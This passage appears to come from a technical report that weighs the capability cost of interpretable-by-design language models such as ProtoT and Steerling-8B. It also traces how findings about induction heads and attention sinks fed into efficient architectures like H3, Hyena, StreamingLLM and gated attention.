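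Mack and colleagues compared their features with those that sparse autoencoders found in the dense models. On three known circuits, they could change the model's answer by editing fewer of their own features than autoencoder features. Their features were also slightly better at indicating whether a given piece of information was present. But their features did worse than those from both kinds of autoencoder on a standard automated test of how well people or models can describe a feature's meaning.

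The strongest argument for the ParityTransformer is that the model demonstrably uses its features, whereas an autoencoder might find patterns that the network does not use. This guarantee covers only what enters the feed-forward blocks. The weights inside those blocks and the attention are as dense as usual. The team tried putting the bottleneck before attention. The model could reach a similar loss, but the features seemed less interpretable, so this kind of constraint does not automatically make a network easier to interpret.

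### Prototypes in place of attention

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer. In this model, called ProtoT, each channel has a learned vector called a prototype. The model compares every earlier token with the prototypes and divides the token's information among the channels according to how well each prototype matches the token. Each channel keeps a running average of what it has received, usually with more weight on recent tokens. The current token then reads mainly from the channels whose prototypes match it best.

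Averaging encourages the channels to specialise, because a channel that carried several unrelated meanings would blur them together. Yordanov and colleagues report that the prototypes come to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman", and that editing a prototype changes the related behaviour with little effect on the model's other predictions. They describe the concepts as only partly disentangled.

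The largest ProtoT model, with 12 layers, had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a standard transformer with the same depth, width and training data. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The losses are therefore the logarithms of the two perplexities, 3.38 and 3.25, so ProtoT's loss is only 4.1 per cent higher and the multiplier is about 2. Putting the 14.3 per cent gap in perplexity into the formula instead would wrongly give a multiplier of about 9.

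The same conversion changes how the penalty appears to scale. Yordanov and colleagues note that ProtoT was 15.0 per cent worse in perplexity at their smaller scale and conclude that its relative performance held steady or improved. But the smaller models had a much higher loss, so the gap in loss was only 3.2 per cent, which converts to a multiplier of about 1.7. The rise from 1.7 to 2 at the larger scale is too small to mean much, especially as the exponent comes from larger models trained on other data, but it does show that a penalty can shrink in one unit while growing in another.

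Longer contexts cause a clearer problem. When the small models had a context of 2,048 tokens instead of 256, the standard transformer's perplexity fell from 78.7 to 61.9, but ProtoT's was 83.0. The multiplier at that length is a little over 3. All information a token receives about earlier tokens has to pass through the 32 averages, which Yordanov and colleagues suspect is the bottleneck. Making the model wider reduced the gap considerably.

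Some of ProtoT's penalty probably comes from avoiding full attention rather than from interpretability. Full attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while ProtoT's grows in proportion to the length. Other researchers have built replacements for attention that need less computation, without trying to make them interpretable, and these have penalties too. In the same large-scale comparison, Mamba had a perplexity of 26.5, and DeltaNet had 31.5, which is worse than ProtoT's.

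There are two more reasons not to rely heavily on this figure. ProtoT is a first version, while researchers have refined standard transformers for years, so the penalty could fall with more work. A language model also rated samples of ProtoT's writing above the standard transformer's, despite ProtoT's higher perplexity. The models are very small and this way of judging them is unreliable, but loss may not capture everything that matters about capability.

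### Steerling-8B and the claim of a fixed offset

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs challenge premise 1 most directly. They built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and say that interpretability "scales with capability rather than against it". If they are right, the penalty stays small as models grow, and premise 2 may also be false.

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer with no special structure for readability. Just before the output layer, where an ordinary model would turn its final vector *h* into scores for each possible token, a concept module rewrites that vector as a sum:

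*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part combines directions for 33,732 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, and the model learned to predict the labels. The unknown part combines about 101,000 unnamed directions that the model learns for itself. The residual is whatever remains.

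Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. A user can see how much a particular concept raised a particular token's score. To keep these explanations short, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time.

To measure the module's effect on loss, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models. Two families predict the next token, one with the concept module and one without. The other two fill in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does, again with and without the module. For each family, they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets, estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget, and fitted a curve to the four results. They conclude that the module shifts the scaling exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and does not impose a growing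 penalty.

The fitted exponents imply that the gap narrows as compute grows. Adding the concept module changed the loss exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 in the next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the masked ones. Taken literally, this means that with every tenfold increase in compute, the models with the module gain about 2 per cent on the ordinary next-token models and about 4 per cent on the ordinary masked ones, and eventually overtake both.

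Madsen and colleagues do not take the curve literally. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in their smallest model, compared with about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The module's large share puts small models at a disadvantage that fades with size, which makes the curve look steeper than it should. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the curves provide little evidence about the penalty in large models.

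The estimated floors on the loss raise the same doubt. For the next-token models, the floor fell from 1.86 without the concept module to 1.19 with it. In principle the floor reflects how unpredictable the text is, which the module cannot change, so the drop is probably an artefact of the fit. The estimates are also highly uncertain, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.49 to 1.59 for the next-token models with concepts and 0.14 to 2.47 for the masked ones.

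The paper describes sweeps "across three orders of magnitude of compute", but the budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The ordinary models stop at 10²⁰, so the models with concepts that used the most compute have no ordinary counterparts at the same budget. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, hundreds of times more than any ordinary model in the comparison.

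The researchers used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, about 4 per cent higher. This is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation, but with the exponent for this family, a 4 per cent miss corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute. A penalty of that size could therefore fall within the forecast's error. The forecast also tests only whether the loss of models with concepts is predictable, since there is no version of Steerling-8B without the module.

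### Steerling-8B and its peers

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which other developers trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11 per cent below the other models' mean of 57.8. It beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

That is a respectable result for a model with less compute, but it is weak evidence about the module because the models differ in data, compute and basic design. Most of the other models' scores also come from their own developers, who may have tested them differently.

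Steerling-8B's lead over the two weaker models also depends on one benchmark of school mathematics problems, where it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Without that benchmark, both models would be slightly ahead of it. Steerling-8B scored only 14.0 on the benchmark before a late stage of training that added more mathematics and code.

The gap widened when the developers trained the models to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, about 26 per cent below the 45.4 average of the five models in that comparison. The module may not be the cause, since the instruction data and training methods also differed. Madsen and colleagues also report mistakes in the original training run, including a schedule that masked too much of the text and damaged the model's general knowledge. Later training repaired much of this damage, but such mistakes could still explain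 some of Steerling-8B's disadvantage.

### What the concept module leaves unread

The module may reduce capability so little partly because it barely restricts the model. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts fail to capture, so as long as it is present, the three parts add up to the original vector and the output layer receives exactly what the transformer produced. Only training pushes the model towards readability. Extra terms in the loss reward it for predicting concepts correctly, and the residual is sometimes switched off so that the model cannot rely on it too much.

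Madsen and colleagues tested models of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. The loss was worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the score levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The researchers kept the residual because of this drop in performance, and because they did not know how the drop would grow in larger models.

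By the paper's measure, about 88 per cent of the prediction in the finished Steerling-8B goes through the concepts. This includes the unknown concepts as well as the named ones, so the share a person could immediately understand is smaller.

The names are reasonably good. A language model compared each name with the words its concept promotes and rated the match 3.8 out of 5 on average. In a separate test, nine people saw lists of words typical of a concept, without its name. They found a recognisable concept 55 per cent of the time and called the list incoherent or noisy 17 per cent of the time.

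More important for premise 1, the module explains only the last step. It can show that a concept such as "legal advice" contributed to a word, but not how the layers below it determined that the concept applied. Those layers do nearly all of the model's computation and are no easier to read than an ordinary transformer's.

The claim that interpretability improves with scale has the same limit. All four of the paper's interpretability measures improved as compute grew, including how well the model predicts concepts and how much of its output passes through them. One would expect a more capable model to do better on these measures, and they do not show whether anyone could follow the computation beneath the module. Weight-sparse transformers were evaluated with a measure closer to that, and longer training made them less interpretable by that measure.

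### Whether deeper readability costs more

The comparison below covers the four models. The multipliers for the weight-sparse models and the ParityTransformer are based on their developers' own estimates and measurements, while ProtoT's comes from converting perplexity with the −0.060 exponent.

| Model | Constraint | Largest scale | Penalty | What becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | About 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero | Tens of millions of nonzero weights, Python only | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Neurons and the connections between them, for simple tasks |
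| ParityTransformer (Mack and colleagues) | Sparse features before each feed-forward block | 1.3 billion parameters | About 8 times the training time (14 times at 205 million parameters) | What enters each feed-forward block |
| ProtoT (Yordanov and colleagues) | 32 prototype channels replace attention in each layer | 12 layers, 512 dimensions | About 2 times the compute, and more with long contexts | How information moves between tokens, in part |
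| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | Concept module before the output layer | 8 billion parameters | Apparently small, but with no matched model at full size | How concepts contribute to each output score |

The penalty may grow with how deeply a model can be read. The model that exposes individual connections has by far the largest penalty, and the one that explains only the final step seems to have the smallest. But four models are too few to establish a relationship, and they differ in many other ways. Much of the weight-sparse model's penalty comes from chips that process scattered zeros inefficiently, and some of ProtoT's comes from replacing attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. Ranking the models by how deeply they can be read also requires judgement, since no single test of readability covers all four.

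Comparisons within a single architecture are better evidence, because less changes at once. In three such comparisons, pushing the same design further towards readability made it less capable. Removing Steerling-8B's residual forced everything through the concepts, and performance fell. Setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Mack and colleagues trained a version of their larger model with extra objectives meant to make its features more distinct, and its loss was 1.2 per cent higher, equivalent to about a 1.2-fold difference in compute.

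However, widening a weight-sparse transformer improves both capability and interpretability, although it requires more compute. The bottleneck before attention in the ParityTransformer produced less interpretable features for a similar loss. A larger penalty therefore does not guarantee a more readable model, and a better design can make a model more readable for the same penalty.

Premise 1 holds in a weak form. None of the four models clearly matches an ordinary one at equal compute, so the direction of the penalty is fairly consistent, although the evidence for Steerling-8B is too loose to rule out a penalty close to zero. The size of the penalty varies widely, with estimated multipliers from about 2 to 1,000 even without Steerling-8B. Premise 2 holds only if the penalty is large enough to deter developers. A multiplier of 100 would certainly deter them, but a company might accept a much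 smaller one for a model whose outputs it could explain to customers. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for weight-sparse transformers and weakest for designs like Steerling-8B, which leave most of the network uninterpreted.

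## Induction heads and the search for cheaper attention

The best-documented case of spillover through knowledge began in 2022, when researchers explained how transformers repeat patterns from earlier in a text. Within a year, others had used the finding to design replacements for attention that need less compute.

### What an induction head does

Suppose a story mentions Mira Okafor once, and a few pages later the word "Mira" appears again. "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never occurred in the training data. If each word is one token, a transformer can make this guess with two attention heads in different layers:

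1. The first head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "Okafor" now also records that "Mira" came just before.
2. At the second "Mira", the later head looks for a position that records "Mira" as its predecessor. It finds "Okafor" and makes that token more likely as the output.

The second head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies such heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's probability. Because the sequence is random, memorised phrases cannot help the model predict it.

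The Anthropic researchers had already found these heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers and wanted to know whether the heads explain in-context learning. They used the term to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more preceding text to use. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracks 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, just as the induction heads formed. When a change to the architecture made the heads form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Knocking out the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning.

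Olsson and colleagues consider this strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but for large models they have mainly correlations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested models with up to 3 billion parameters on synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much worse, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The heads matter for tasks of this kind, but whether they account for most in-context learning in ordinary text is still uncertain.

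### What state-space models lacked

A state-space model avoids the steep cost of full attention on long texts by keeping a running summary of fixed size. At token *i*, it computes

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

where *u* is the input, *x* the summary and *y* the output. Generating another token takes the same work however long the text is. But these models were worse than transformers at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, set out to learn why.

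They used two small artificial tasks. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

and has to output 2, because 2 followed "a" earlier. This is the same ability as completing "Mira" with "Okafor". The second task, named after induction heads, has a single special token, and the model must recall what came after it. Fu and colleagues justify the choice by citing the argument of Olsson and colleagues that such abilities account for most in-context learning.

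They then trained two-layer models on each task. Two of the models used existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS). They designed a new layer, H3, in response to the results.

| Model | Induction-head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

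Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens in different places. The matrices *A* and *B* are the same at every step, so whether the model stores the 2 cannot depend on the "a" before it.

### The H3 layer on an example

H3 adds a shift and two multiplications. Like attention, it first turns each token into a query *Q*, a key *K* and a value *V*. It then computes

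output = *Q* × memory(shift(*K*) × *V*)

The shift is a state-space model whose matrix *A* moves each entry of the summary down one place, so the layer can read the previous token. The memory is a second state-space model that can hold information over the whole sequence. In the simplest case, it adds up everything it receives.

The table below shows how one part of the layer, which handles the key "a", processes the example. It is simplified from a construction in the paper's appendix. *K* and *Q* are 1 on "a" and 0 elsewhere, and *V* is the digit's value on a digit and 0 on a letter.

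| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *K* after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *V* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted *K* × *V* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory (running sum) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Q* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

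The shift moves the 1 that marked "a" to the next token, so the first multiplication passes the 2 into memory and blocks the values 4, 3 and 1. The second multiplication keeps the memory's output at 0 until "a" appears again. Other parts of the layer handle "b", "c" and "d" in the same way, and their queries are all 0 at the final token.

If the pair "a 2" appeared twice, the running sum here would wrongly reach 4. The appendix avoids this by writing each value as a binary code. Repetition then only scales the code, and a later step can still decode it.

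Like the first attention head in the induction circuit, the shift gives each token information about what came before it, and the multiplications do the matching.

### What H3 and Hyena gained

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. Some used no attention, and others, called hybrids, kept attention in two of their twelve layers. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

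| Design | No attention | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer reached 20.6. H3 without attention came close to that score, and the hybrid beat it. By the rough conversion used earlier, the improvement from GSS to H3 without attention is about what doubling the compute would give.

Scores on the artificial tasks only partly predicted these results. S4D scored higher than GSS on both tasks but had higher perplexity on real text. H3 without attention also did badly on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. A version trained on 400 billion tokens averaged 40.4 without examples in the prompt, compared with 50.8 for a transformer of the same size and 53.9 for the hybrid.

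The hybrid also generated text faster. With 1.3 billion parameters, it was 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size after a 1,536-token prompt, and about 1.5 times as fast after a 512-token prompt. The speedup comes from the fixed-size summary, which state-space models had before H3. The paper also introduces a faster method, unrelated to induction heads, for training such models on graphics processors.

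Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, then removed attention altogether. Hyena generalises H3 by alternating more multiplications with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier tokens. A small network generates the weights, so a longer convolution does not need more parameters.

To choose among designs, the team made the recall task harder by increasing the number of possible tokens. H3 got 92 per cent right with 10 possible tokens but 10 per cent with 40, while Hyena got 85 per cent with 40 and a transformer got 82. Across the five designs the team compared, those with better recall also had lower loss on the Pile, a large collection of text.

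At 355 million parameters, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, compared with 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer trained on the same number of tokens. It used about 18 per cent fewer arithmetic operations, which Poli and colleagues round to 20. They report that the Hyena operator ran twice as fast as FlashAttention, a highly optimised form of attention, on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

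But Hyena became faster than FlashAttention only once sequences reached somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, because it uses the chip less efficiently. The language models in the perplexity comparison used sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so the saving in operations would probably not have made training faster.

Both teams credit interpretability research. Fu and colleagues write that work on the mechanisms behind transformers and similar explorations "have informed the design of H3". In the post announcing Hyena, Poli and colleagues write that it "would not have been possible without" several lines of research, including "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". They also credit earlier long-sequence models and work on convolutions in the same sentence, so it is weaker evidence for interpretability than the quoted phrase alone suggests.

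### Why the recall test was too easy

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that the problem of replacing attention with something cheaper was not close to solved, even though Hyena could solve associative recall and match a transformer's perplexity. The team, which overlapped with those behind H3 and Hyena, trained 17 language models and compared their errors token by token. They marked a token as needing recall if it completed a token pair that had appeared earlier in the text but was fairly rare in the training data.

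Only 6.4 per cent of tokens met this description, but they accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between attention and its replacements. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena had a perplexity of 3.83 on these tokens, compared with 1.98 for attention. On all other tokens, Hyena's perplexity was 10.75 and attention's was 10.62. A transformer with 70 million parameters recalled better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

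Hyena also lagged further behind the transformer overall than it did in its own paper, probably because Arora and colleagues compared it with a stronger one. Its loss at 360 million parameters was about 2.7 per cent higher, which converts to a multiplier of about 1.5. At this sequence length, Hyena used only about a fifth fewer operations, which did not make up for the higher loss.

The earlier test had misled researchers because each sequence contained one question, always at the end, about a small set of possible tokens. Real text requires many recalls, at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. Hyena's filters use the same weights for every input, so they are inefficient at linking tokens whose distance changes from one passage to the next. Arora and colleagues prove that to solve the harder task, models of this type must become wider as the text gets longer, while attention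 can solve it at a fixed width.

"Zoology: Measuring and Improving Recall in Efficient Language Models" recovered most of the missing performance by adding a little attention where the text repeats itself. Its best hybrid models closed 97.4 per cent of the gap to a transformer, and the models' computation still grew more slowly than the square of the text's length.

### Mamba and the hybrids

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) changed the state-space model itself by making the matrices *B* and *C* depend on the current token, along with a step size that controls how fast the summary changes. A step near zero leaves the summary almost unchanged, so the model can ignore a filler word. A larger step adds more of the new token and removes more of what the summary held.

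Gu and Dao motivate this change with two artificial tasks. In the first, the model must copy certain tokens and skip the others. The second is the induction-head task, for which they cite Olsson and colleagues. They report that Mamba solves both, even on sequences of more than a million tokens. On language, they report that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matches transformers twice its size and generates text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

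The Mamba models keep H3's short look back at nearby tokens and its multiplication, but they update their summary by a different rule. Gu and Dao built Mamba's basic block by merging H3's with the feed-forward block of a transformer, and they describe H3's shift as an ordinary local convolution. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the later Mamba-2 similarly. The model first forms a "local memory" of nearby tokens, then updates its summary, and then multiplies the result by a term that depends on the input.

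Developers have also kept building hybrids. Together AI, a company that worked with the Stanford lab behind H3, made StripedHyena by grafting together parts of transformers and Hyena. The company reports better quality than transformers at every training budget it tried. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, about a more recent model, argues that hybrids beat pure transformers both in theory and on benchmarks. Both claims come from the models' own developers.

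The influence of induction heads is harder to see in these later hybrids. Unlike the case for H3, the case for Olmo Hybrid starts from expressivity, the range of functions a model can learn. The most lasting practical lesson may be to keep some attention for exact recall and use more efficient layers for the rest, but researchers had already combined GSS with attention before H3.

### What would have happened without the finding

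The citations show that interpretability research influenced these designs, but not that the designs depended on it. Much of what went into them predates that research.

Interest in the problem came before the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford lab, wrote in March 2023 that it had been working on longer sequences for two years, so it started about a year before that paper. State-space models for long sequences were also in use by then.

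Associative recall is a much older idea than induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace it to 1969 and its use in machine learning to at least 2014, and Fu and colleagues take their version from a 2016 paper. A team looking for the weaknesses of a new sequence model could easily have tested it on associative recall without having heard of induction heads. H3's multiplications also have earlier sources. Fu and colleagues took them from linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation, and compare them to the gates in older recurrent networks.

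Even the shift had a parallel in RWKV, a separate project that Poli and colleagues date to 2021. RWKV mixes each token with the one before it when computing queries, keys and values. In *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* (2023), they explain that this mixing lets a model form induction heads, and describe it as a very short convolution like those in Hyena. The RWKV team introduced it because earlier designs of this kind could not match attention on language. The team may have added the mixing after the project began, but it shows that ordinary attempts to lower the loss can produce the same component.

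The hybrid results come closest to an experiment on the question. GSS came from another team and did badly on the induction-head task, yet with two attention layers it reached a perplexity of 19.8, compared with 19.6 for H3. By the same rough conversion, that difference corresponds to about 6 per cent of compute, and another pair of training runs might reverse it. Once a model has some attention, it can apparently use that for recall, and a layer designed for recall adds little.

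There is also evidence that the finding helped. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to fix failures they had found using two tasks, and without attention its perplexity was 3 points lower than that of GSS. The older task, associative recall, would by itself have made the problem look milder, because GSS got 78 per cent of it right. On the task named after induction heads, GSS barely beat guessing.

Olsson and colleagues also gave designers a reason to take such small tasks seriously by linking them to in-context learning in real language models. Without that link, a team that tried associative recall might have treated a score of 86 per cent as good enough. Hyena's short filters also have a fairly specific connection to interpretability, since Poli and colleagues compare them to a modified transformer in the induction-heads paper, where mixing each key with the previous one allowed even a single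 layer to form induction heads.

The induction-head finding probably led to H3 and Hyena sooner, perhaps by months, and improved them more than it improved the hybrids that followed. It is less likely that the field would have missed these ideas without it, because the lab was already working on the problem, the recall test was available, and another project had arrived at a similar component. The later correction in *Zoology* came from sorting a model's errors on real text, which does not require looking inside the model.

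This spillover, whatever its size, came from post-hoc study of ordinary transformers. The clearest evidence came from small models without feed-forward blocks, which are easier to analyse, but nobody had constrained their weights or activations to make them readable. The case therefore shows that mechanistic insight can reach capability research through knowledge alone, but not that interpretable-by-design models produce such insights.

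## Attention sinks and retrieval heads in deployed models

Deployed software and models also use findings about attention. One finding concerns the attention sink, a token, usually the first in the text, that many heads attend to heavily although it provides no useful information. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced it to how attention weights are calculated.

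### Why heads attend to the first token

An attention head gives each token it can see a score, *s*, for how well that token matches what the head is looking for. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weightᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

The head's output is a sum of information from the tokens, scaled by these weights. The weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. If four tokens all score −3, each gets a weight of 0.25, the same as if they had all scored 3.

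Trained models solve this by giving the first token a high score, which draws weight away from the other tokens. Another solution is to add a learned number, exp(*b*), to the softmax denominator, which takes up weight without belonging to any token. The table shows both solutions with invented scores and *b* = 2.

| Case | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tokens score −3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 |
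| Token 1 scores 2, the others −3 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |
| The same, after token 1 leaves memory | none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| All score −3, with the learned term | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.026 |

In the second row, the head attends almost entirely to the sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the sink's contribution as nearly constant across inputs, like a fixed offset. In the last row there is no sink token, and the head's output is close to zero. With the learned term, the head can still attend strongly to a relevant token. If one of the four tokens scored 5, it would get a weight of 0.95.

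Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can see them. To test whether the meaning of these tokens mattered, they replaced the first four with line breaks, and the model worked almost as well.

### StreamingLLM

While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. The cache grows with the text, so long conversations become slow and expensive. Window attention limits this growth by keeping only the most recent tokens, but performance often collapses as soon as the first token drops out of the window.

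The third row of the table shows why. Without the sink, the weight on each irrelevant token rises about fiftyfold, from 0.007 to 0.333, and the head passes much more of the information it had learned to suppress into the model.

Xiao and colleagues fixed this with StreamingLLM, which permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache alongside the recent ones. It also numbers positions by their place in the cache, so they stay within the range used in training. The method needs no retraining. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40.

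The damage varied between models. Restoring the four tokens cut Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59, but Falcon-7B's only from 17.9 to 12.1. Llama-2-7B needed all four tokens, while Falcon-7B needed only one. The team attributes the need for several tokens to training data that lacked a consistent first token, which led the model to use several early tokens as attention sinks.

With StreamingLLM, perplexity stayed stable over texts of 4 million tokens. Generation was up to 22.2 times as fast as with the only other method of acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. StreamingLLM is no more efficient than plain window attention, since both caches are the same size, but it keeps the model working.

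StreamingLLM allows endless conversations but not longer memory, because the model still cannot use anything between the first four tokens and the recent ones. Xiao and colleagues state that several serving tools have adopted it, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Many developers can therefore use it, though this doesn't show how many do.

### Building the sink into the model

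Xiao and colleagues also tried building a sink into models from the start. They trained three models with 160 million parameters each. One was ordinary, one had a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one used the programmer Evan Miller's formula, which adds 1 to the denominator (the learned term above, with *b* fixed at 0).

The model with the learned token reached a perplexity of 18.01 using that token and a window of recent text. The ordinary model needed two of the text's initial tokens to reach 18.05. Miller's formula helped less, and the model using it still relied on other early tokens. The learned token did not appear to harm performance on standard benchmarks.

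Later models made the term in the denominator learnable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two downloadable models in which each attention head has its own learned term. OpenAI likens this term to Miller's formula and to attention sinks, and explains that it lets a head attend to no token. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model gives the sink a share of the weight, then discards that share without rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1.

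The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the sinks account for 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters. The learned term may be especially useful in this model because half the layers use a window of only 128 tokens. Once a text exceeds that length, the heads in those layers can no longer attend to the first token, but they can always use the learned term. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same kind of term, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, so at least two developers had released models with it by 2026.

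It is harder to know how much the term improves them, because OpenAI's description of the architecture includes no comparison with a version that lacks it. The term may not fully replace the old sink. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model put most of its attention on extra keys and values that researchers had added to each head. But the gpt-oss term has no value, so a head cannot use it to add a constant to its output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that gpt-oss still uses very large activations at the first token for that purpose.

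### A component that makes circuits cleaner

Weight-sparse transformers sacrifice the most capability of the interpretable designs, but one of their parts seems to reduce capability hardly at all. Gao and colleagues, citing StreamingLLM, added a learned sink term to every attention head in some of these models. They found that this made the attention circuits cleaner without substantially affecting the loss.

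The circuit that tracks nested brackets shows how a sink can help. One of its heads has to turn the estimated depth of the list into a yes-or-no answer, and it does this by comparing a score with the sink. If only one token matters, its weight is

1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *s*))

With *b* = 2, a score of −3 gives a weight of 0.007 and a score of 5 gives 0.95. The head is therefore nearly off in a flat list, where the score is far below the sink, and nearly fully on in a nested list, where the score is far above it. When the head is on, it makes a double closing bracket more likely. Without a learned term, some token would have to serve as the sink, and anyone tracing the circuit would have to work out why the head attends to that token.

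Researchers who wanted cheaper text generation thus supplied a part that made a network easier to read.

### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, changed the attention layer itself. The team, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

gated output = output × σ(*XW*)

Here *X* is the vector for the current token, *W* is a learned matrix, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, even though its attention weights still add up to 1.

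The team compared more than 30 variants. The main tests used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The ordinary version had a perplexity of 6.026, and the best gated version had 5.761. Using about the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A simpler gate, with a single number per head, added just 1.6 million parameters and still lowered it to 5.792. The gates slowed the models by less than 2 per cent.

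By the rough conversion used for the interpretable models, the drop in perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute. The gain was much smaller in a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, equivalent to about 8 per cent more compute. The gate also made training more stable. In one set of runs on a trillion tokens, the ordinary model failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated model performed better at that rate than it had at a lower one.

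The gate nearly eliminated the attention sink, cutting the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 per cent to 4.8 per cent. The model also improved, but other variants in the same experiments suggest that losing the sink was not the reason.

| Variant | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Gate on the values, before the head combines them | 29.7% | 5.820 |
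| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |

The gate that could not fall below 0.5 barely reduced the attention sink but still produced nearly half of the improvement. The shared gate produced about 85 per cent of the improvement, though much of the sink remained. Qiu and colleagues credit part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity. Without a gate between them, the two matrices that process a head's information are equivalent to a single, fairly limited matrix.

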